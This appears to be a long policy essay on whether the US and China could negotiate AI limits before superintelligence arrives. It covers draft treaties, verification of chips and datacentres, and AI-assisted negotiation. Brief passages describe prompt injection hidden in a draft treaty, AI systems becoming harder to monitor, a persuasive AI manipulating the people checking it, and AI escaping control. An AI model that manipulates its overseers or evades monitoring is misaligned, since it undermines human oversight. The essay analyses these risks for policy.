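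Drafts prepared in advance go out of date. The ban was strict when MIRI published it, since training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 had taken about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, four times the limit. If algorithmic efficiency has tripled since then, a developer could now get close to R1's level without breaking the ban. If it has grown ninefold, a permitted model could be considerably better than R1. Scher and colleagues expect negotiators to adjust the numbers, but that would reopen one of the hardest questions when they had the least time to settle it.

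The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026) presents its plan as a story, called Plan A, in which the United States and China make a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Co-author Thomas Larsen told Axios in *First look* (2026) that the aim was to spread the development of superintelligence over "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

In *A Short Summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, each country declares its computing power, and then everyone stops training new models. After a long negotiation, training resumes under rules that require companies to publish their algorithms. Each side also builds its new datacentres where its rival could easily seize them, China's in Canada and America's in Mongolia. The owner would destroy its chips rather than let its rival take them, so if either country left the deal, both would lose their computing power.

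| Proposal | What starts the restraint | Limit | Parties | Staging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scholefield and colleagues, March 2025 | Auditors find the risks unacceptable | A pause on development, with audits above a compute threshold | States, through a network of safety institutes | Start with measures available now and adapt them as research advances |
| Scher and colleagues, November 2025 | Governments decide to adopt the draft | No training above 10²⁴ FLOP, and restrictions on research | The US and China, then as many countries as possible | Locate chips, monitor them, then allow more uses as tools improve |
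| AI Futures Project, July 2026 | An alarmed US president proposes a deal in 2029 | A pause, then a ceiling on capability that rises in step | The US and China, then the rest of the world | Pause, negotiate, resume, pause again in the mid-2030s |

### The 2029 date

The AI Futures Project chose 2029 because a concrete scenario needs concrete dates, and it said it wanted something like the plan "soon". In the project's November forecast, Lifland and colleagues, several of whom also wrote the plan, expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, so a deal in 2029 would come at least a year too late to prevent one. In the scenario, the deal starts about a year before an automated coder arrives, which is an earlier milestone than a superhuman AI researcher. With the same lead time, governments would need to start a deal now or would already have missed their chance.

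The plan could still be viable without the date. Lifland and colleagues now call for companies across the whole industry to pause first, and for governments to negotiate an international agreement afterwards. A member of the project has explained that waiting is tempting because political will should grow as AI affects more of the world, but dangerous because hidden projects become much more worrying if the deal starts deep in an intelligence explosion.

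Plan A's order of steps helps if time is short, because training stops before the long negotiation begins, so only the standstill has to be ready in time. But an immediate pause might require shutting down many datacentres, since outsiders can't yet tell training from other work.

A short first text would also leave less to argue about. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a mostly favourable review, predicts that the plan's cap on robots would be the hardest part to negotiate. A per-person limit would shrink China's lead in robots, while the United States would object to a limit based on how many each country already had. The reviewer would leave the robot cap out of the main deal for a year or two.

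### Disputed triggers

A conditional commitment depends on the parties agreeing that the condition has been met. The snapback clause for Iran shows how this can fail. In August 2020, two years after leaving the nuclear deal, the United States tried to use the clause, and 13 of the Security Council's 15 members objected that the United States no longer had the right to. Britain, France and Germany used it in August 2025, and the UN declared the sanctions back in force a month later. Iran, Russia and China called the move void. The clause was written so that no country could veto it, but it couldn't make Russia and China enforce the sanctions.

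An AI trigger would be easier to dispute. Suppose a treaty required a pause once AI progress at a leading company reached twice its earlier pace. METR's report on Anthropic contains estimates above and below that level, so any government could cite an estimate that supported the answer it wanted.

Tests of dangerous abilities have a similar problem. Scholefield and colleagues cite Luca Righetti, who argues that an AI that fails such a test is probably safe, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. A model that answers biology questions well may still be unable to help a novice make a weapon. Righetti would first ask what evidence would convince policymakers, such as a controlled trial of whether novices could make a weapon with AI's help, and then design the test to provide it. Others would require developers to show that a model was safe before going further. That would make the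 trigger harder to block, because a dispute would leave the pause in place.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical review, contrasts AI with nuclear deterrence, where radar can show both sides that missiles are in the air. Evidence of an AI takeoff would be more like a verdict from a panel of experts "notorious for disagreeing among themselves". A government might also destroy its rival's chips for reasons other than a takeoff. For example, China might gain from wrecking both countries' datacentres if its economy depended less on AI than America's.

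The critic's main complaint is that Plan A has no procedure for settling disputes. In the scenario, a Chinese company makes a breakthrough in 2031 that American regulators want banned and Chinese regulators consider safe. The two presidents threaten and shout at each other until Xi agrees to a ban on both sides. The critic asks whether the plan is to hold a "regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". A Plan A co-author replied that the team had debated how much structure to add and would welcome a better design, and that even a loose deal would improve on today's race. That may be true, but the critic answered that governments might refuse to sign such a loose deal, because they would be exposing a growing share of their economies to a rival without knowing how the two would resolve a disagreement.

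### Signing before the leader is known

Two rivals may both accept a limit while neither knows who will win, but the leader may reject it once it pulls ahead. Suppose a state values mutual restraint at 3, winning a race at 6 and losing it at −4. If its chance of winning is *p*, the race is worth 6*p* − 4(1 − *p*), or 10*p* − 4. At even odds this comes to 1, so the state prefers restraint. Once *p* passes 0.7, it prefers to race. If two such states agree about the odds, both will sign only while each has between a 30 and a 70 per cent chance of winning. If both are overconfident and each puts its own chance at 75 per cent, neither will sign.

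This is a good reason to sign early. But a state that signed at even odds and later saw its odds rise to 75 per cent would have reason to withdraw, or to deny that the trigger had occurred. Preparing an agreement in advance therefore doesn't remove the commitment problem.

Dave Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, thinks Plan A avoids the question of relative power. It offers China access to American algorithms and time for its companies to catch up, so China might accept it but Washington probably wouldn't. A deal that preserved the American lead would look to Beijing like containment. Like Daley, he thinks inspections can't give a state a reason to keep accepting limits, especially as the balance of power changes. Friedman also objects that the scenario goes from immature monitoring prototypes to worldwide enforcement in about three years. The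 November forecast would leave closer to one year.

Friedman reports that the plan's drafters individually give it a 3 to 15 per cent chance of happening, and put the chance of its collapse or serious impairment within ten years at about 48 per cent. If that risk were constant, it would be about 6 per cent a year, so a deal made in 2029 would have roughly even odds of reaching 2040 intact.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* doubts that China would see itself as the loser. The critic puts the American lead in AI models at about eight months and notes China is ahead in electricity, batteries and industrial robots. The author who replied conceded that a confident China would have less reason to want a deal, but added that the United States would then have more reason to want one. The party falling behind generally wants limits most. This is only partly reassuring, because a deal requires both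 governments to want it at the same time.

Friedman would have governments begin with narrow steps, such as notifying each other of incidents, running common tests for a few catastrophic abilities and allowing limited inspections of civilian datacentres. Governments could reverse these steps if relations worsened, so they would risk less by agreeing. But the steps would slow AI very little at first, and if the window is about a year, there may be no time to build on them.

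### Shared goals and ready text

The policy researcher David Manheim argues that negotiators don't need the details of an AI treaty before they start. He thinks it matters most that governments share a clear goal and can verify and enforce an agreement. His example of failure is the pandemic treaty, which governments began planning in 2021. They never agreed on what it was meant to prevent, and the text they adopted in 2025 contains few firm obligations. Nuclear powers, by contrast, shared the goal of avoiding nuclear war and kept adding treaties as new problems appeared.

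Manheim expects drafts like MIRI's to have little influence on any real treaty. He compares detailed global schemes to the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal to put atomic energy under international control. The Soviet Union offered its own plan with much the same goal, but the two sides couldn't agree on how to reach it. That example also counts against Manheim, because the superpowers shared a goal but didn't agree to limit their missiles until 1972. In Syria, Washington and Moscow had a common goal and a ready text, so it's unclear from that case which mattered more.

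The drafters would accept part of his argument. Scher and colleagues call their draft an end goal and expect negotiators to change it. The AI Futures Project says it wrote a scenario partly to expose weaknesses that would stay hidden in a more abstract proposal. According to Astral Codex Ten, the project also wanted governments to have a plausible plan available when a crisis made them look for one. Leaders can learn sooner from a draft which questions they will have to settle, although a draft can't make them want an agreement.

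On 23 November 2026 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera. His proposal most resembles a framework treaty, and Trump's opposition to global AI rules is an obstacle to it. Even if governments met the deadline and then moved as quickly as they did to protect the ozone layer, they would not add limits until spring 2030.

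## Whether AI can speed negotiation

Governments can prepare an agreement before talks begin, and they might use AI to finish the talks sooner. Negotiators draft and translate text, work out what the other side wants most, look for packages of concessions both would accept, and search each clause for loopholes. Officials at home study evidence about the rival's weapons and try to win over legislators and the public. AI can do some of this work quickly, but most published experiments involve volunteers or simulated countries, not governments bargaining over their own security.

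### Finding words both sides accept

The best-known experiment used the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. Members of a small group each write a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model writes many candidate statements of the group's common ground. A second model predicts how each member would rank them, and the system counts these predicted rankings as votes. The members then rank the leading candidates themselves and criticise the winner, and the system revises it.

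*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024) describes a study in which 5,734 participants took part and found the AI's statements clearer, more informative and less biased than those of human mediators. The margin was modest. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that just over 56 per cent preferred the AI's version. Groups were also less divided afterwards.

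The AI wrote its statements in seconds, while human mediators needed several minutes. A round on one question still took about fifteen minutes, because participants had to read, write and vote. *Habermolt* (2026) likewise says that such systems speed up the mediator without reducing the work for participants.

A harder test took place during the war in Gaza, when from April to July 2024 more than a hundred Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders answered questions anonymously and voted on one another's answers. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) describes how an algorithm picked out answers with strong support even in the group that liked them least. Models from OpenAI's GPT-4 series turned these into joint statements, which human experts reviewed. The final statements, including five addressed to world leaders, each had the support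 of at least 84 per cent of participants on each side.

A dialogue of this kind takes each participant an hour at most, but the whole process took months. The organisers ran separate rounds with three groups before bringing them together, partly because the groups distrusted each other. The participants already worked for peace and had no territory or weapons to give up. Konya and colleagues call the project a case study, and it had no comparison group. The project shows that AI can help hostile communities find shared language, which American and Chinese diplomats also need, but it doesn't show that AI can get either side to concede anything.

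### Looking for trades

*AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026) tested mediation in a dispute where each side wanted something from the other. In the study, 164 people played an online seller accused of sending the wrong basketball shirt, and an AI played the angry buyer. Each seller had an AI mediator, a novice human mediator or no mediator. The AI mediator calmed the dispute significantly better than the human mediators did and suggested more trade-offs, such as a refund in return for removing a bad review. The evidence that it also led to better deals was only marginally significant.

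Both kinds of mediator could see how much each side cared about every issue. Governments hide this from each other, and they would hesitate to tell a mediator that might leak it. AI could estimate a rival's priorities from speeches and intelligence reports, but the quality of its suggestions would then depend on the accuracy of those estimates.

The central trade in SALT wasn't hard to find. Johnson's 1968 plan already combined limits on defences and offensive missiles, as Kissinger's 1971 offer did. An AI might have suggested the package on the first day of talks in Helsinki, but the two governments might still have taken a year to decide they wanted it.

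AI agents can also bargain with each other. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) had 253 people write instructions for agents, which then held about 120,000 negotiations over furniture, leases and jobs. Agents told to be warm reached more deals but got less from the deals they reached, while dominant agents got more from theirs.

More capable models may bargain more fairly. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a simulation of supply contracts, GPT-5.2 earned $2,059 per deal on average as the buyer, while the older and weaker GPT-4o-mini earned $3,349, because GPT-5.2 left more for the seller. These averages exclude deals in which either side lost money. Balanced deals make agreement easier, but a government that saw this result might tell its AI to be tougher, and Vaccaro's experiment suggests that it would then reach fewer deals.

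Simulated diplomacy gives mixed results. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play opposing leaders in a nuclear crisis. Threats more often led the other side to escalate than to comply. The models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but none chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026), AI agents representing nations had steadier relations when they could send each other one short, non-binding message before each move.

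*Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) compared models with people in 1,000 negotiations from an online version of the board game Diplomacy. All the models still fell short of the human players at reassuring others and sharing personal thoughts. Reassurance matters in disarmament talks because a state thinking of giving up a weapon needs a lot of it.

These simulation results do not predict how real talks would go. *TradeWar* (2026), which tests AI agents on trade negotiations, warns against using its results for policy, and the same caution applies to the other simulations. Newer models may also no longer have some of these weaknesses.

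### Loopholes, monitoring data and public opinion

Before signing a treaty, negotiators could ask AI to find every way of obeying its words while defeating its purpose. *Treaty-Following AI* (Maas and Olasunkanmi, 2025) warns that states or their AI agents might exploit such loopholes later. Using AI to search for them could save months of expert work on a technical text like a perplexity limit. But negotiators may still leave a known loophole open, as Nixon did with MIRVs, a loophole American officials had seen before the SALT talks opened.

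AI may save the most labour in reviewing monitoring data. Kimpson's power sensors could raise thousands of false alarms an hour in a large datacentre, too many for people to investigate. AI could compare each alarm with network traffic and maintenance records and send the few it couldn't explain to human reviewers. Officials would still have to decide whether to accuse the other government of cheating.

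AI is already very good at persuading the public. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In one, AI systems and elite debaters argued for British policies in text conversations that typically lasted about fourteen minutes. The AI shifted opinions by 4.6 percentage points more than the debaters. Across the first two experiments, 48 per cent of people who initially opposed a policy supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to people of various skill levels. AI also raised more than three times as much money for charity as professional fundraisers.

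A president could use such a system to build support for a treaty, but the treaty's opponents could use one too. The companies that an agreement would restrain own the most capable models, and some of them might oppose it. The experiments tested members of the public, not senators, who have staff, donors and settled positions.

### What remains slow

Suppose a negotiation would normally take *N* years, AI could help with a fraction *f* of the work, and it would make that part *s* times as fast. If the steps follow one another, the new total is

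*N*(1 − *f* + *f*/*s*).

If drafting and analysis make up 40 per cent of a three-year negotiation, they take 1.2 years. AI that made them ten times as fast would cut that to 0.12 years. The other 1.8 years would not change, so the negotiation would still take about 1.9 years. Even if AI did the drafting and analysis instantly, it would take 1.8 years.

| Share of the time AI can speed up | Twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Instant |
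|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.7 years | 2.5 years | 2.4 years |
| 40% | 2.4 years | 1.9 years | 1.8 years |
| 60% | 2.1 years | 1.4 years | 1.2 years |
| 80% | 1.8 years | 0.8 years | 0.6 years |

The 40 per cent figure is an assumption, but the SALT talks make it plausible. The United States and the Soviet Union announced the outline of a deal in May 1971 and took another year, or 40 per cent of the thirty months of talks, to settle the details. AI could not have done the political bargaining that took up some of that year, but it could also have helped with studies in the months before the announcement.

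Decisions took up most of the remaining time. Kissinger waited while Soviet leaders prepared for a party congress. The Joint Chiefs had to accept limits on weapons they wanted, and the US government took eight years to trust satellite evidence. An AI agreement would also need people to install monitoring equipment in datacentres. AI could even add to the human work, because every ministry would have to read the extra drafts and analyses it produced.

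The time saved still matters when the window is short. On Christiano's forecast, a three-year negotiation has a 16 per cent chance of finishing within the window, and cutting it to 1.9 years raises the chance to 33 per cent. If leaders also halved the time spent on the other steps, the talks would take about a year and the chance would be 63 per cent. AI could encourage this by giving leaders fewer technical reasons to wait. The human steps can go faster when leaders insist. In 1968, Johnson's officials agreed on a position in eight weeks after failing to do so the year before.

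### Whose AI, and who checks it

American and Chinese negotiators would each be reluctant to accept the other country's model as mediator. Even a neutral system could unintentionally favour one side. The Habermas Machine, for example, tended to give minority views too much weight after participants had criticised its first statements. Researchers could measure that bias because they had data from many groups, but it would be harder to measure in a treaty negotiation, which happens only once.

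Each government could instead use its own AI in private and leave the bargaining to people. If governments let the AIs bargain, using models from different makers could make a deal less likely. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) found that models generally agreed more often with opponents from the same maker's series, though GPT-4o-mini was an exception. Some of Vaccaro's participants used prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in a message to trick the AI that reads it, and a rival could hide such instructions in a draft treaty.

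The two governments might each run a copy of the same openly available model and check that their answers match. That would stop either side from secretly altering its copy. The model could still have a bias from its original training, and inspectors can't yet reliably find such a bias by looking inside a model.

Persuasive AI could also manipulate the negotiators. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that an AI with goals of its own might influence the people responsible for checking it, and in these talks it would be advising negotiators on limits to AI. Their results suggest that restricting the AI's output could partly protect against this. When they held the AI to roughly the debaters' writing speed and message length, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. A government could restrict its AI to short memos that staff had time to check, but it would lose some of the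 speed it wanted.

AI inspectors would also need monitoring. Developers often use one AI to monitor another by reading its actions and its written reasoning. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that several of the properties that make this possible are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, add that some are weakening faster than AISI expected. Inspectors could rely on simpler programs like Kimpson's, which do one job and are easier to test. These would be safer for sorting alarms but could not be used to judge whether an unfamiliar training method broke the rules.

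### AI that keeps a state's promises

AI might help most by making promises easier to believe. Rendall and colleagues mention this possibility in their survey of how advanced AI could affect international relations, citing Nick Bostrom among others. They note that binding commitments could help with coercion as well as cooperation. A state might bind itself to sabotage any rival that built superintelligence, which would make MAIM's threats more credible and mistakes more dangerous.

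Maas and Olasunkanmi propose supporting cooperation with treaty-following AI, which would obey its government except when an order would break a particular treaty. Before acting, it would compare its plan with the treaty's text and refuse if the two conflicted. If the United States used such agents for AI research and had agreed to cap training runs, the agents would refuse a later president's order to exceed the cap. This would ease the commitment problem, and more so as AI took over more of the research.

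*Mind The Gap* (2026) questions whether an AI can decide a point of law by reflecting on it. Lawyers disagree about what treaties mean, and a government could train its agents to prefer the reading that suits it, or replace them with agents that ignore the treaty. China would therefore need to verify which agents the Americans were using, which would require much the same access to datacentres as checking the training runs directly.

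The AI that would help most, a superb negotiator or a reliable interpreter of treaties, may arrive only after AI has become a superhuman researcher, when little of the window might be left. In Patel's view, AI research is easy to automate because it has measurable targets. Diplomacy has few, since nobody can tell whether a treaty works until years after it is signed. But AI can already help with drafting and translation. The Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders got that help from models that were already far behind the leading ones by late 2026, so governments have little reason to wait for better models.

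## Whether short timelines make restraint easier

Few companies can build the most advanced AI today, and few factories can make the chips it needs. Optimists can therefore reply to pessimists that if dangerous AI comes soon, governments will have less time to agree on limits but may also have fewer companies and factories to oversee.

1. If dangerous AI comes soon, only a few organisations in two countries will be able to build it.
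2. They will need large datacentres that outsiders can see.
3. Their chips will come from a narrow supply chain.
4. Rivals can agree and check more easily when there are few of them and they are limiting things inspectors can count.

Therefore a short window may contain a smaller task.

Short timelines make restraint easier only if they shorten *L*, the time the remaining steps take, by more than they shorten *W*, the window. Astral Codex Ten says that if AI takes longer, a university's hardware could become enough to train a dangerous AI. States that distrust each other could then no longer make a deal, because anyone could be hiding a few scattered supercomputers.

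### Two countries, many companies

The first premise is roughly true of countries. Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American, and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, ranging from four to fourteen months. Other countries were further behind. Mistral Medium 3, a French model from May 2025, scored lower than DeepSeek-R1, which had come out in China four months earlier.

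The gap has been harder to measure since then. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the US frontier, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. In July the Beijing company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat leading American models in tests of front-end coding. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) concluded that it had "all but erased" the American lead. Tests of one kind of coding are weak evidence for that, and CAISI had only one benchmark, with 41 tasks, for estimating K3's skill at cyberattacks.

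The measured gap between Chinese and American models also depends on the method. An analyst can compare a Chinese model with the nearest American model above or below it, or fit a trend line to each country's models and measure the distance between the lines. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous scaling01 prefers trend lines because companies release models at irregular intervals. None of these methods include models that American companies have built but not released, so the true gap may be larger than the public one.

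The premise is less true of companies. Three American companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, compete at the frontier. In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) counts dozens of Chinese companies with competitive models. Some are unexpected entrants, such as Meituan, a food delivery company that joined the race in June 2026. By the end of that month, its LongCat 2.0 was among the three leading models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI.

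An agreement could still have just two parties if each government can control its own companies. But inspectors and spies would have more Chinese developers to watch. Gul points out that China's AI industry has no single point of failure, which also makes it a poor target for the sabotage that MAIM relies on.

### Large datacentres and hidden chips

The largest AI projects are becoming easier to see. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says that OpenAI needed about 25,000 chips to train GPT-4 and that a single frontier model could need millions by 2030. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project estimated on the *80,000 Hours* podcast (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026) that about 99 per cent of the computing power relevant to AI is in large datacentres that countries could declare. His group similarly thinks governments could trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips.

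But a developer needs much less compute to catch up than to lead. Epoch AI's data include these examples:

| Model | Country | Released | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | US | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | China | January 2025 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 139 |
| GPT-5 | US | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150 |
| Kimi K2.5 | China | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148 |

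Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 less than six months later, with about an eleventh of the compute. Epoch AI calls its estimate of GPT-5's compute speculative, so the true ratio could be quite different.

A run of that size would fit in a small facility. An Nvidia H100 chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If developers got 40 per cent of that in practice, 2,400 H100s would need ten weeks to do as much computation as Kimi K2.5's training used. CNAS (2025), another Washington think tank, describes a smuggler who reportedly handled an order for 2,400 H100s, worth $120 million, for a customer in China. Smugglers relabelled some shipments as tea or toys. A Chinese founder estimated in 2024 that the country had more than 100,000 H100s despite the export ban.

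This comparison makes cheating look easier than it is. Developers run many experiments before the final training run, the smuggled chips went to many buyers, and Kimi K2.5 is not the kind of AI that would justify a treaty. The second premise therefore holds for whoever reaches a dangerous capability first, but it weakens every year afterwards. Suppose the first dangerous AI needs 100,000 chips. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, a developer could train an equivalent AI with 1,000 chips after about four years and with 100 after about six. If efficiency grows ninefold each year, it would take half as long.

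The AI Futures Project is more optimistic. According to Astral Codex Ten, its plan assumes a few decades before dangerous AI fits on academic hardware. Both that figure and its estimate of more than a decade for a hidden project depend on algorithms improving much more slowly than they do now. The plan includes some easy ways to slow this progress, but stopping it entirely might take measures that look authoritarian.

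### A supply chain that is splitting in two

Only a few companies design advanced AI chips, chiefly Nvidia in the United States and Huawei in China. Few factories can make them, and the best belong to TSMC in Taiwan. Those factories depend on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML has managed to build. Two governments that wanted to control new chips could station auditors at a small number of sites.

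The United States has already shown that it can quickly demand better records. Chinese companies can't buy the best American chips, but they have been renting them in other countries. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule against this, which took effect at once. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) reports that overseas datacentres serving companies from China and several other countries must now identify their end users, and that chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need additional licences. Inspectors tracing chips for an agreement would want the same information.

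The rule also gives Chinese developers a reason to use chips that American officials can't trace. Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months, and The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that the company expects to need twelve months or more if it loses all its overseas computing. Meituan trained LongCat 2.0 without any Nvidia hardware, which shows that Chinese chips can train a competitive model, but not that China can make enough of them. The AI Futures Project forecast that SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, would still be catching up in 2027 and 2028, with lower yields and worse performance than TSMC.

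The supply chain will therefore probably stay narrow for the next two years. But an American inspector can't trace a Huawei chip through Nvidia's sales records. As China replaces American chips with its own, verification will depend more on access to Chinese factories, which Beijing would have to grant.

### Models that spread without chips

Unlike a chip, a trained model is a file, and nobody can recall its weights once its developer has published them. Epoch AI found that between January and May 2026 the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones. An agreement that froze AI at the current frontier would therefore also have to restrict publication. Otherwise, anyone with enough chips might soon be able to run and modify a model almost as good as the frozen ones.

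Stealing a model could close the gap faster. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), an investigation of security at American AI laboratories, found severe vulnerabilities. American datacentres rely on Chinese manufacturers for key components, many of which an adversary could tamper with. ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*, an interview with two experts on chips, raises the question of whether espionage will make export controls obsolete. It probably won't make them completely obsolete, because a thief still needs chips to run the stolen model. With a tenth as many chips as the owner, the thief could run about a tenth as many copies.

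Chinese developers also learn from American models by distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. According to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs* (2026), Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found increasingly sophisticated distillation methods. American agencies have accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models. But analysts quoted in Osmonbekov's *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (2026) don't think distillation alone explains China's progress.

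Kokotajlo thinks Chinese progress depends so heavily on American progress that slowing the United States would slow China too. He would have Washington regulate its own companies first and then invite Beijing to do the same. If he is right, the first step needs only one government. But China would still catch up with the paused American models before it slowed, and it might then carry on alone.

### Whether two parties agree faster

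The fourth premise seems intuitive. If each party independently has a 70 per cent chance of accepting a text, two parties will both accept it 49 per cent of the time, and five parties will all accept it only 17 per cent of the time.

The historical averages don't show this advantage. In Guest's figures, nuclear arms agreements between Washington and Moscow took slightly longer on average than multilateral agreements, even though he began counting later for the Washington-Moscow agreements. They may have taken longer because the subjects were harder. Even so, the figures give no reason to expect two AI rivals to reach agreement quickly.

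Larger groups can also proceed without a reluctant member, whereas either party to a two-party negotiation can block an agreement. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, took effect in 1970, although France and China didn't join until 1992.

SALT I is a difficult case for the optimists because it met most of their conditions. Two countries owned nearly all the world's nuclear weapons, and satellites could count missiles years before the talks began. That concentration made a verifiable agreement possible but gave neither government a reason to sign one. The Soviets still held out for a secure force and rough parity.

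The United States and China have a similar problem now. On 18 November 2026 Xi called for Asia-Pacific economies to coordinate more closely on AI. According to Stan, American officials said Trump would not raise Nvidia when he met Xi the next day and the talks would focus on carrying out last year's trade agreement. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) said the new chip restrictions could strain relations further. Chips are the easiest part of AI to count, but the two governments are in dispute over them.

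Kokotajlo suggests a more hopeful comparison, with the United States and the Soviet Union in the Second World War. The two countries had been hostile before the war, but during it their officials coordinated continually instead of relying on one big treaty, even while Soviet spies were stealing secrets from the Manhattan Project. However, Germany had already invaded the Soviet Union, so Soviet leaders didn't need persuading that the danger was real.

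### A bigger prize for the leader

The leader in advanced AI has more to gain from staying ahead when few others can build it. CSIS describes export controls as half of a strategy to hold China back while the United States reaches human-level AI first. Anthropic also argues for using chip controls to keep America ahead, and says there is limited time to do it. A government that believes this strategy is working will be reluctant to trade the controls for a treaty. Finke expects states' incentives to be sensitive to the size of the gap.

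In the earlier example, a state valued restraint at 3, winning a race at 6 and losing it at −4. If its lead gives it an 80 per cent chance of winning, it values the race at 4 and refuses restraint. Those numbers leave out the chance that the AI escapes control, which Kokotajlo considers the main difference from nuclear weapons. A president doesn't expect his own missiles to turn on him. If the state values losing control at −10 and gives it a probability *x*, the race is worth

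4(1 − *x*) − 10*x*,

or 4 − 14*x*. Restraint is then better whenever *x* exceeds about 7 per cent. Christiano's estimate of the risk of an AI takeover, about 10 per cent, would be enough to change the leader's choice. Concentration makes a limit harder to sell to a president who trusts his country's AI developers, but much less so to one who doesn't.

### Keeping an early agreement

An agreement signed while AI is concentrated has to last as the technology spreads. During a pause, algorithms improve, as the earlier calculations for a compute cap showed, and the supply of chips grows. Kokotajlo warns that if a deal collapsed, the race could restart with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power as before. For that reason, his group's plan has both sides lose their new datacentres if either leaves the deal.

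A short timeline makes this worse because the agreement starts earlier. Researchers will have had less time to learn how to control AI, so they might need the pause to last ten years. By then, an agreement between two governments based on a list of large datacentres might no longer be enough, and the parties would have to bring in other countries or limit research itself.

### Slow and fast takeoff

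A short timeline could make restraint easier if governments take AI seriously only when they see it reach human level. In that case, a longer timeline would bring more developers and cheaper training but no extra diplomacy.

Suppose that governments do wait this long, and that concentration halves the median time to reach an agreement, from four years to two. No evidence supports so large an effect, so this favours the optimists. The earlier model then gives these chances of signing in time, using Christiano's sixteen-month window for a fast takeoff and an eight-year window for a slow one:

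| | Fast takeoff | Slow takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Short timeline, two-year negotiation | 31% | 96% |
| Long timeline, four-year negotiation | 9% | 80% |

The short timeline does better in both columns, but the speed of takeoff matters far more. The comparison leaves out verification tools, which a long timeline would give engineers time to finish. If these take a median of two years from the start of the window, the chance that both the tools and the agreement are ready in a fast takeoff falls from 31 to about 21 per cent. If concentration doesn't speed up negotiation, the short timeline loses its advantage, and the unfinished tools make it slightly worse than the long one.

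The comparison changes more if governments worry early. They could use the years before human-level AI to negotiate, so a long timeline would give them a long window even if takeoff were fast. In the model, with the spreads held fixed, the chance of finishing in time depends only on the ratio of the median window to the median negotiating time. If the window shrank from eight years to sixteen months, a four-year negotiation would have to shrink to eight months to keep the same 80 per cent chance. Having fewer parties is very unlikely to save that much time.

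The optimists' argument therefore works best for a short timeline followed by a slow takeoff, provided governments sign an agreement near the start, before the technology spreads. A lead is also worth less in a slow takeoff, so the leader gives up little by accepting a limit. A seven-month lead is about 6 per cent of a ten-year takeoff, which leaves a rival years to respond. The same lead is 58 per cent of a one-year takeoff, and the leader could be more than halfway to superintelligence before its rival had begun.
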